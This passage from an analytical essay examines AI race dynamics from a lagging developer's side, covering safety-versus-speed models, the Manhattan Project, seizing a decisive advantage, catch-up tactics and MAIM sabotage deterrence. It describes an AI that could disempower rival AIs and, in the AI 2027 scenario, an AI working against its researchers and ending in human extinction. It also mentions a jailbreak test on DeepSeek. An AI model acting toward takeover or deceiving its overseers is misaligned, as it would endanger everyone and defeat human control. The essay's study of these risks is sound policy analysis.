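where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score lead of 0.2, A has a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. When *m* is 50, A is almost certain to win.

Decisive races are more dangerous because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of winning. The simplest case is one in which A and B know that they are exactly level and both choose safety level *s*. If B trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 per unit trimmed, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, where *e* is enmity. B also loses 1/2 per unit, because it would have won half the time anyway and would now win with a less safe system. The gain and the loss are equal when

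*s* = 2 / (*m* × *e*),

up to the limit of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, both states choose complete safety as long as *m* is 4 or less. At *m* = 10 their safety level falls to 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster, and at *m* = 20 the chance is 80 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three levels of knowledge as Armstrong and colleagues. They prove that a race is always at least as safe when neither state knows either state's capability as when each knows only its own (private knowledge). When each state knows both capabilities (public knowledge), the risk depends on the gap between them.

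Suppose *m* is 10, enmity is 0.5, and A and B learn that A's capability is 0.4 higher than B's. Solving the model's equations gives safety levels of about 0.77 for A and 0.51 for B, and a disaster risk of about 29 percent. If they learned instead that their capabilities were equal, the risk would be 60 percent.

Whether public knowledge is better than private knowledge on average depends on how decisive the race is. If the highest score always wins and capabilities vary widely, public knowledge is more dangerous. Under public knowledge, the danger comes from pairs of states with similar capabilities, which are much more common than the pairs of weak states that create the danger under private knowledge. If capabilities are spread evenly, two states have a 19 percent chance of being within a tenth of the range of each other, but only a 1 percent chance of both being in the bottom tenth.

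As luck becomes more important, two states that know they are close in capability gain much less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. In the paper's illustration, with a maximum capability, *µ*, of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge once *m* falls below 6. When *m* is 6, a score lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning.

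It isn't clear which side of that line AI development is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and the route to success is well understood, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch's index could come from luck or from developers having nearly equal capabilities, so they don't settle the question.

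The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state chooses less safety, because it shares the benefit of its own caution with its rival. Each state's safety level is a quarter lower than in the basic model if neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.5, and both states' safety levels count equally, unless the limit of 1 on safety applies. The basic model therefore predicts too much safety if B's systems are already dangerous while it is behind.

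### The missile gap

In all three versions of the model, states have correct beliefs about the odds, even when they do not know their rival's exact capability. But a rival may try to mislead them. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, and estimated that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building its own missiles as fast as it could.

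When the United States learned in 1961 that it was not behind, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Its mistake had helped to start the build-up, but it kept building after learning the truth, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

Hiding progress can sometimes prevent a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the Soviet satellite Sputnik with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons. Sputnik's launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. South Africa completed its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its rivals, who did not know about the weapons, did not race to match them. But these cases were chosen to illustrate the model, and they differ in many ways besides secrecy, so they are weak evidence that secrecy made the difference.

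### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that have agreed, openly or tacitly, to keep to the safety threshold. In this version of their model, a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a system, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing gains on its rival until the lag has passed. The rival then starts racing too, but it can't close the gap. If *L* is the lag and *g* is the speed at which the threshold rises, the cheating firm's permanent lead is *L* × (1 − *g*).

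Firms will not hold back if the hazard is low, however short the lag in detecting cheating, and they can hold back at any lag if the hazard is high enough. At hazards in between, restraint lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the profit figures from the earlier example, a threshold that rises at half the firms' top speed, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above that threshold, the longest workable lag is about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Developers that see less danger in racing therefore need to detect cheating much sooner.

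Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. Inspection would help B because B could check whether A had slowed down, and A could check that B meant to stop once it drew level. However, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at any lag, so inspection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model also assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, so it leaves out accidents during internal testing and understates the value of an early warning.

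### The race against a German bomb

The most famous mistake about who was ahead began with a reasonable fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could be split. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it soon controlled the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling Czechoslovak uranium.

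Nobody yet knew whether an atomic bomb was practical. Early estimates of the uranium it would need ranged from 44 tons to 1 pound, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, made the lowest estimate in March 1940. They thought Germany might already be working on a bomb, and that the best protection would be to have one too.

By 1942 leaders of the American programme thought Germany could be as much as a year ahead. That year the US Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The project developed several ways of producing bomb material in parallel, so that the failure of one would not cause a delay. Its spending reached about 0.4 percent of American GDP.

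Germany was already scaling back its atomic weapons research. Early in 1942 its army concluded that atomic weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who left the project as a modest effort to build a reactor. So the Allies were starting a crash programme to catch up with a country that had largely stopped trying to build a bomb.

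Haste also affected how they weighed the dangers. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until after the first test, according to Emery-Xu et al. The paper attributes the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about German progress.

The same uncertainty led to attacks in Norway. German scientists planned to use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to control the reaction in their reactor. Their main source was a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. A British glider raid in November 1942 ended in disaster, and the Germans executed the captured survivors. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the plant's heavy water equipment, but the Germans had it working again within months. American bombers attacked the plant in November 1943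 and killed about twenty civilians. When the Germans tried to move the remaining heavy water in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, and 18 people died.

The attacks probably delayed the German reactor, but they did not stop a bomb, because Germany had no serious programme to build one. Even a working reactor would have been only an early step towards a weapon.

British intelligence had come to doubt the German threat by early 1944, but the Americans wanted firmer evidence. They sent Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the advancing armies and search for German laboratories. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers showing that the Germans had not achieved a self-sustaining reaction, which the Americans had done two years earlier. Goudsmit later recalled saying that the Allies would now not need to use their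 own bomb, to which an American officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the work to deter Germany from using a bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he left by the end of the year. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

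In a 1985 essay, Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He also remembered hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

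Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested the bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The German scientists had been wrong about the race too. Ten of them were in British custody when they heard about Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe it because they had assumed that they were ahead. The Germans had felt little urgency, while the Allies had rushed because they thought they were behind.

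The project's response to discovering its mistake is more worrying for B than the mistake itself. By late 1944 the project had factories, a large workforce and new reasons to continue, and only one scientist is known to have left because the original reason no longer applied. A developer that races only because it thinks it is behind could easily end up in the same position. It would have a better chance of stopping if it decided in advance what evidence would make it stop and gave someone outside the project the power to enforce that decision.

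### Where the wartime comparison fails

The Allies and Germany were already at war, and Germany would probably have used the bomb if it had built it first, so the Allies had good reason to prepare for the worst even on thin evidence. By overestimating Germany, they lost mainly money, labour and the lives of those killed in the raids, whereas they might have lost the war if they had underestimated it. A company that is three months behind another is in a different position, because if it overestimates its rival, its own unnecessary haste could cause the disaster it fears.

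The war also ruled out most of B's gentler options. Apart from a slight fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the Allies feared that a German bomb would work, so their scientists had no reason to help Germany build it more safely. With AI, B does have a reason to help A build more safely, because a failure of A's system could also harm B.

AI companies are unlikely to be as wrong about one another's progress as the Allies were about Germany's, because they test each other's released models and hire each other's staff. They could also ask to inspect each other's laboratories, as the Allies could not with Heisenberg's. Two rival states would find inspection harder to arrange than two companies would, but they can at least negotiate over it while they are at peace.

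## Gaining a decisive advantage from behind

A lagging developer that tries to win outright may want a decisive strategic advantage rather than just first place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as enough superiority for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him in *Against racing to AGI*, give military force as one way to achieve it.

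Leading the market gives a company much less power than a decisive strategic advantage would. While OpenAI held its long lead with GPT-4, its rivals were building the models that overtook it. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could have stopped them. It could also have defied its own country's courts and army, so a company with this kind of power over its rivals must also have it over its government.

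A temporary military edge isn't enough either, because its holder must also be prepared to use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Gwern Branwen's online essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow immediately. That might have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it.

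*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for what it calls a decisive military advantage. AI has to increase a state's military power in a very rapid leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also has to overcome existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons.

The argument that B should try to seize such an advantage has four premises:

1. The first developer to reach a certain level of AI can dominate all the others.
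2. B can still get there before A.
3. B would use the power better than A would.
4. The added risk of disaster is worth taking.

Most published arguments for racing are aimed at the United States, which is already ahead, so they contain little about how a lagging developer could win.

### Could the first developer dominate?

The best reason to think so is that AI can help build better AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the result could be an intelligence explosion that turns a short lead into a wide gap in ability. The leader could then use millions of AI researchers to develop weapons, find weaknesses in its rivals' computer systems and plan its strategy.

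Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, worked out the timing in a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their model, the first AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower the second. The second AI starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The first one dominates if

attack time < lag + defence time.

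The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so this time drops out of the formula.

The model is about AIs that act on their own, but the same comparison applies to developers that control their AIs. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If A is three months ahead, A can attack on day 30, but B's defence will not be ready until about day 110. If B overtakes A and gets a week ahead, A's defence will be ready on day 27, three days before B can attack. The same technology would let A dominate B but not let B dominate A, because B's lead would be a week instead of three months.

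The chance of a single winner depends heavily on the estimates of the lag and of how long attack and defence take. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone who is confident that the lag will last months and that attack and defence will each take days should put that chance at 92 percent or more. In another example, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3 (assuming the unit is days), and the chance is only 0.3 percent.

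They tentatively expect attacks to be quick. In cybersecurity, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. However, a defender that invests enough may find nearly all of its weaknesses, and the lag is likely to be shorter when more developers are competing.

A nuclear power also has a defence before its AI is ready, because an attacker would have to disable its missiles and submarines as well as its computers, which would probably take longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could delay their manufacture. A developer might be able to dominate a rival whose AI was fifteen levels behind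 but not one whose AI was a single level behind.

Branwen asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two, since its success would prompt other countries to start racing. It could sell them the technology, hack their AI projects, or seek international approval to bomb those projects. Or it could do nothing and enjoy rapid economic growth until they caught up. The winner could ask its AI for a better idea, but that would not help if the winner refused to carry out the only plans that worked. A company would have even fewer lawful choices.

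A developer also has to stay in control of its AI to have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an intelligence explosion would make this harder, even though such fast progress also makes it more likely that the first AI could dominate the world.

### Ways to catch up

To train and run its models, B needs computing power, or compute, which means advanced chips and the data centres that house them. A lagging company in the leader's own country can buy as much as it can afford, but American export controls restrict a Chinese company's access to the best chips.

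Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, describes how Chinese developers have tried to get around this. Anthropic is an interested party, because it competes with those developers and wants tighter controls. The paper cites an analysis predicting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

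Some Chinese developers have obtained American chips anyway. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. American officials and journalists have reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

Other developers use the chips abroad. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. American law controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so this is not smuggling. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

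B can also copy A's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of A's stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and reports that OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. A former ByteDance researcher described distillation as a shortcut that saves Chinese developers from producing their own training data.

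The White House has published a memo on these attacks, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill against them. Anthropic also wants a law that makes clear the attacks are illegal, and wants to let American companies share information about them more easily. A developer can make copying harder by limiting access to its best models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026.

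Distillation alone is unlikely to put B ahead, since B can use it to copy only the models that A makes available, but it is more useful for keeping B close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so A has to work harder for each advance than B does to catch up.

Stealing the model itself would give B more. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and they think quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get companies even to level 4. A company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A state could therefore probably steal A's weights,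 although none of the cases Anthropic describes is a theft of weights.

Lagging developers can also pool their chips, data and researchers, and a government can pay for this or order it. China's government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, according to Anthropic, but Chinese developers still complain of a chip shortage. Pooling can also hurt B if it is a company in the same country as A, because their government might give B's computers to A.

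Finally, B can save time by doing less safety work. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one of DeepSeek's models with a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are evidence of weaker safeguards, but they don't measure how much time DeepSeek saved.

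Anthropic estimates that the best American models are still at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and hopes tighter controls could extend the lead to between one and two years. If its account is right, smuggling, distillation and state support have kept Chinese developers competitive without giving them the lead.

### What theft buys in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a lagging Chinese developer called DeepCent tries most of these methods. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind the leader, an American company called OpenBrain, and China has 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, some of it from smuggled chips.

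China's government nationalises AI research, and the country's best researchers gradually join a group led by DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the model OpenBrain is using to speed up its research. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little immediate damage because DeepCent has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. The US government also sends military and intelligence staff to improve OpenBrain's security.

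By August DeepCent has improved Agent-2 but is still two months behind. It is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. China's share of computing power has fallen to 10 percent, almost all of it now used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent. New export restrictions will probably widen the gap, and China has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain. In the version of the story where OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

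DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain has shrunk in months since mid-2026 but has grown in the amount of research it represents. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, so a six-month lag at that pace equals about nine months of ordinary research. The speed-up reaches 10 times in June 2027 and 25 times in August. At those rates, a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary research.

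The theft of Agent-2 also makes OpenBrain less able to slow down and make its AI safe. In September its researchers find signs that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them, and the safety team asks to stop using it until they know more. Company leaders object that DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and the race eventually ends with AI killing everyone, in China as well as the United States.

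The writers chose these numbers, so the story illustrates their views and is not evidence that theft would fail. They think progress in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. DeepCent might have overtaken OpenBrain if it had owned more chips or stolen a later model.

A rival with resources similar to the leader's would have a better chance. In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. The race is closer than in the original scenario because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

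### Would B use the power better?

B has the strongest case for gaining a decisive advantage when A is a dictatorship and B is a democracy. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to spy on and punish their citizens, and Anthropic warns that AI could do much of that work instead. Anthropic cites the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data and monitor communications to control the population.

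But the leading developers are American, so this is an argument for the leader to stay ahead. China's government would see things differently. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who hopes democracies could use AI to bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

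The claim that B would use the power better can mean better for B or better for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on self-interest because it is easier to show that a state's victory would benefit that state than that it would benefit everyone. Almost any developer would rather hold such power than be subject to it, but this gives nobody else a reason to want that developer to win.

A developer can easily confuse the two because of self-serving bias, the tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour. If A and B each believe the world would be better off with them in charge, at least one of them is wrong. B's confidence is therefore weak evidence that it is right, since A may be just as confident.

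Commercial interests can add to the bias. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing advanced AI first. OpenAI has also cited the race with China to argue against rules on using copyrighted material. The companies may be right about China, but they would have a financial reason to make these arguments even if they were wrong.

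A small bias could change B's decision. In the earlier example, A's system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and B's has a 70 percent chance, so B should prefer A to win as long as B's enmity is below about 0.22. If a fair assessment would put B's enmity at 0.15 but B puts it at 0.25, B will try to win when it should let A win.

B also might not get to decide how the power is used. If B is a company that intends to share the benefits with the world, its government could take over the project. A government could end up weakening democracy while trying to defend it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat other states would also give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home. A race would make this worse, because the state would have to work quickly and in secret, without consulting the public.

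If B got ahead by stealing A's model and skipping safety tests, outsiders would have little reason to trust it with unlimited power. B could give them better evidence that it is trustworthy by accepting binding limits on its power before it won.

### Is the added risk worth taking?

B can argue that A is racing anyway. If A will cause most of the danger whatever B does, B adds little to it by racing too, and might avoid being dominated.

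Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this argument with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to race. The numbers show how good each result is for one player, B, and only their order matters.

| Assumptions | Neither races | Only B races | Only A races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
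| The winner may also be unable to dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, B does better by racing, whatever A does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The extra danger in the middle row makes a race worse for both, but racing is still B's best choice. In the bottom row, B gains nothing by racing alone, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer always the better choice.

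With those numbers, however, racing never makes B worse off, and it makes B better off if A races. So their argument also depends on B's choice influencing A's. They think a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Writing in 2025, they also thought the United States and China were not yet truly racing. B has less influence if A is already going as fast as it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

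The answer in that case depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with A's victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If that made a race with A worth −1 to B instead of 1, B would do better to stay out of the race and get 0.

B also has to consider how much danger it would add by racing. If racing doubled the speed of progress, safety researchers would have half as much time to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaced it. Better AI might make up for some of that loss if it also speeds up safety research, as supporters of racing expect. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that laws, treaties and public debate cannot speed up in the same way.

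Safety tests are also less useful to a developer that doesn't have time to fix the problems they find. Suppose B has overtaken A and leads by a week when it discovers a problem that will take six weeks to fix. B must either use an unsafe system or lose its lead. A could have fixed the same problem during its three-month lead and still finished first.

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is self-defeating even if its supporters are right about the stakes. They start by assuming, as those supporters do, that the first state to build a superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

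If so, a state that tries to build a superintelligence threatens the survival of its rivals, and they might go to war to stop it. The state could avoid war if its rivals did not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that they do. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the state could not be sure of winning.

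If the project did succeed, the state would have to control an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces and could also threaten the state itself. Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when losing control is most likely.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would prefer that nobody raced over racing alone, and it races only because it expects the others to. In the table, this would make "Only B races" worth less than 3. The states could then avoid a race if each could verify that the others were not trying to build a superintelligence.

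For a lagging state, the risk of war could be greatest just before it won. While the lagging state is well behind, the leader expects to win and has little reason to attack. As the gap closes, the leader loses that confidence. It then has a strong reason to stop the lagging state from finishing its system, and its own AI is equally advanced. A lagging company would have more to fear from governments, including its own, than from a rival company.

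The Manhattan Trap argument shows that racing is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than losing. A state could accept the whole argument and still race because it was sure that its rival would not stop. Stopping the race also depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. That looks less likely in 2026, when the companies with the most advanced AI sell it to the public and use it to develop the next generation. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

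B could expect AI to bring the winner large but limited benefits rather than a decisive advantage. A would then have less reason to go to war to stop B from winning, but B would also have less to lose by coming second.

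## Sabotage and threats against the leader

A state that cannot overtake the leader could instead try to stop it by damaging what it has built. This would not require better chips or researchers than the leader has. The threat of an attack might be enough to make the leader slow down.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers have strong reasons to make such threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect each power to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give one state sole control of a superintelligence. If every such project would provoke an attack, no state would gain by starting one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

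They argue that B has two reasons to act. If A builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, A could dominate B. If A loses control, the AI could destroy them both. B can therefore see A's project as a threat even without knowing how careful A is. A has the same reasons to threaten B's project in case B catches up.

The clearest trigger for an attack is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. This could set off an intelligence explosion. Running a public chatbot would not be a trigger, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop ways to tell the two activities apart.

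*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the attacker has the advantage. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its research and reduce its lead.

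The strategy follows an escalation ladder from covert interference to open force, so that each step warns A and gives it a chance to back down. States would also discuss what would provoke them, let each other inspect data centres, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that would alarm a rival. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that mutual threats of this kind would slow both sides.

Some lagging states might not want to stop the leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might let American companies develop AGI first, steal the results and make better use of them. An attack would then destroy something China hoped to copy.

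### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, and find that none of them clearly carries over to AI. The main differences are:

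| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might soon give a rival dominance |
| When the threatened state acts | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What the other side loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |
| Whether the trigger is visible | Usually, because radar and satellites detect missiles | Only partly, through spying or inspection |
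| Whether the response would work | Almost certainly, because enough weapons survive | Uncertain, because a damaged project can recover |
| Whether the weapon could act by itself | No | Possibly, if developers lose control of the AI |
| Whether both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. B therefore doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike. Nor does it need to identify itself, since A might hold back for fear of sabotage even if A could never prove who was responsible. And MAIM only has to last some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. They think American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel than nuclear deterrence.

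But in that case a nuclear power acted against a much weaker state that had no nuclear weapons. A lagging state that threatened the United States would be confronting a nuclear power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. In his account, peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to launch one.

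### Whether B could see the danger in time

B has to find out what A is doing and respond before A finishes, so the threat works only if

detection time + decision time + attack time < time from trigger to superintelligence.

Suppose B needs four weeks to confirm that a recursion has begun, two to decide what to do and one to act. B will be in time if the recursion takes six months, but too late if it takes one month.

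Hendrycks and Khoja believe B would have enough time, because in most projections they have seen, a recursion takes months to years. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is less confident, since some accounts of a sudden breakthrough allow only days or hours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, similarly objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a trigger so close to the finish leaves almost no room for error.

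A's progress is hard to detect partly because spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can notice a better algorithm. Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. B could miss a similar breakthrough and do nothing, or it could attack because A was buying chips that were only meant for a national cloud computing service. B might also run serious risks to stop a project that was nowhere near success, as happened with the wartime raids on German heavy water.

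A recursion might also have no clear beginning. MIRI expects the speed-up that AI gives to AI research to grow smoothly. The leader could approach full automation of AI research in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threat. However, a state that shuts down another country's power grid knows it is making a serious attack, whereas A might automate its research gradually without realising that B found the latest step intolerable. Minor sabotage could serve as a warning, but only if A could tell it from an ordinary technical fault.

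### How much an attack would achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay A. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In two war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly. The MIRI essay's writer had not seen even missile strikes halt development in any game, though he acknowledged that the sample was small.

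A delay might also make A less careful. If sabotage cuts A's three-month lead by two months, A can no longer finish its six weeks of safety work without risking first place. Unless the attack persuades A to stop racing, B has made a dangerous system more likely.

Limited damage also makes the threat less believable, because B has less to gain from carrying it out. Suppose A is about to win safely. B's enmity is 0.5, so B would lose 0.5 if A won, and it would lose 1 in a war, as much as in an AI disaster. If B attacks and no war follows, the attack has an even chance of ending A's project for good, and otherwise A still wins. B should then attack only if the risk of war is below one in three. If the attack has only a 10 percent chance of ending the project, the risk of war has to be below about 9 percent. B would accept a higher risk if it also feared that A might lose control of its AI.

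Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible at all, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would at least know its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because MAIM would only slow the race rather than create a standoff in which nobody tries to win.

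### Whether the conflict would stay limited

A could respond to sabotage by attacking B's data centres, and the two states might then move on to other targets. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

Their decision would depend partly on whether AI could defeat their nuclear forces, which James Fearon doubts. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, he adds that a nuclear state could answer any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, B has much less reason to attack A's project, because A could not conquer B even after winning the race. Otherwise, B has a strong reason to attack, but A would still be protected by its nuclear weapons.

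Fear of an attack could also cause one. Arnold describes a spiral in which each state expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to a breakthrough, so each wants to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* adds that protecting projects from hackers could make matters worse, because missiles might then be the only way left to threaten them.

States that are far behind in AI could be especially dangerous. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a competitor with hopeless technology does not gamble on deploying it, but a state in that position may still have an army. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models.

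They argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could start a conflict under any policy. But they also want governments to accept attacks on AI projects more readily as self-defence, which would make it easier to order an attack based on wrong intelligence.

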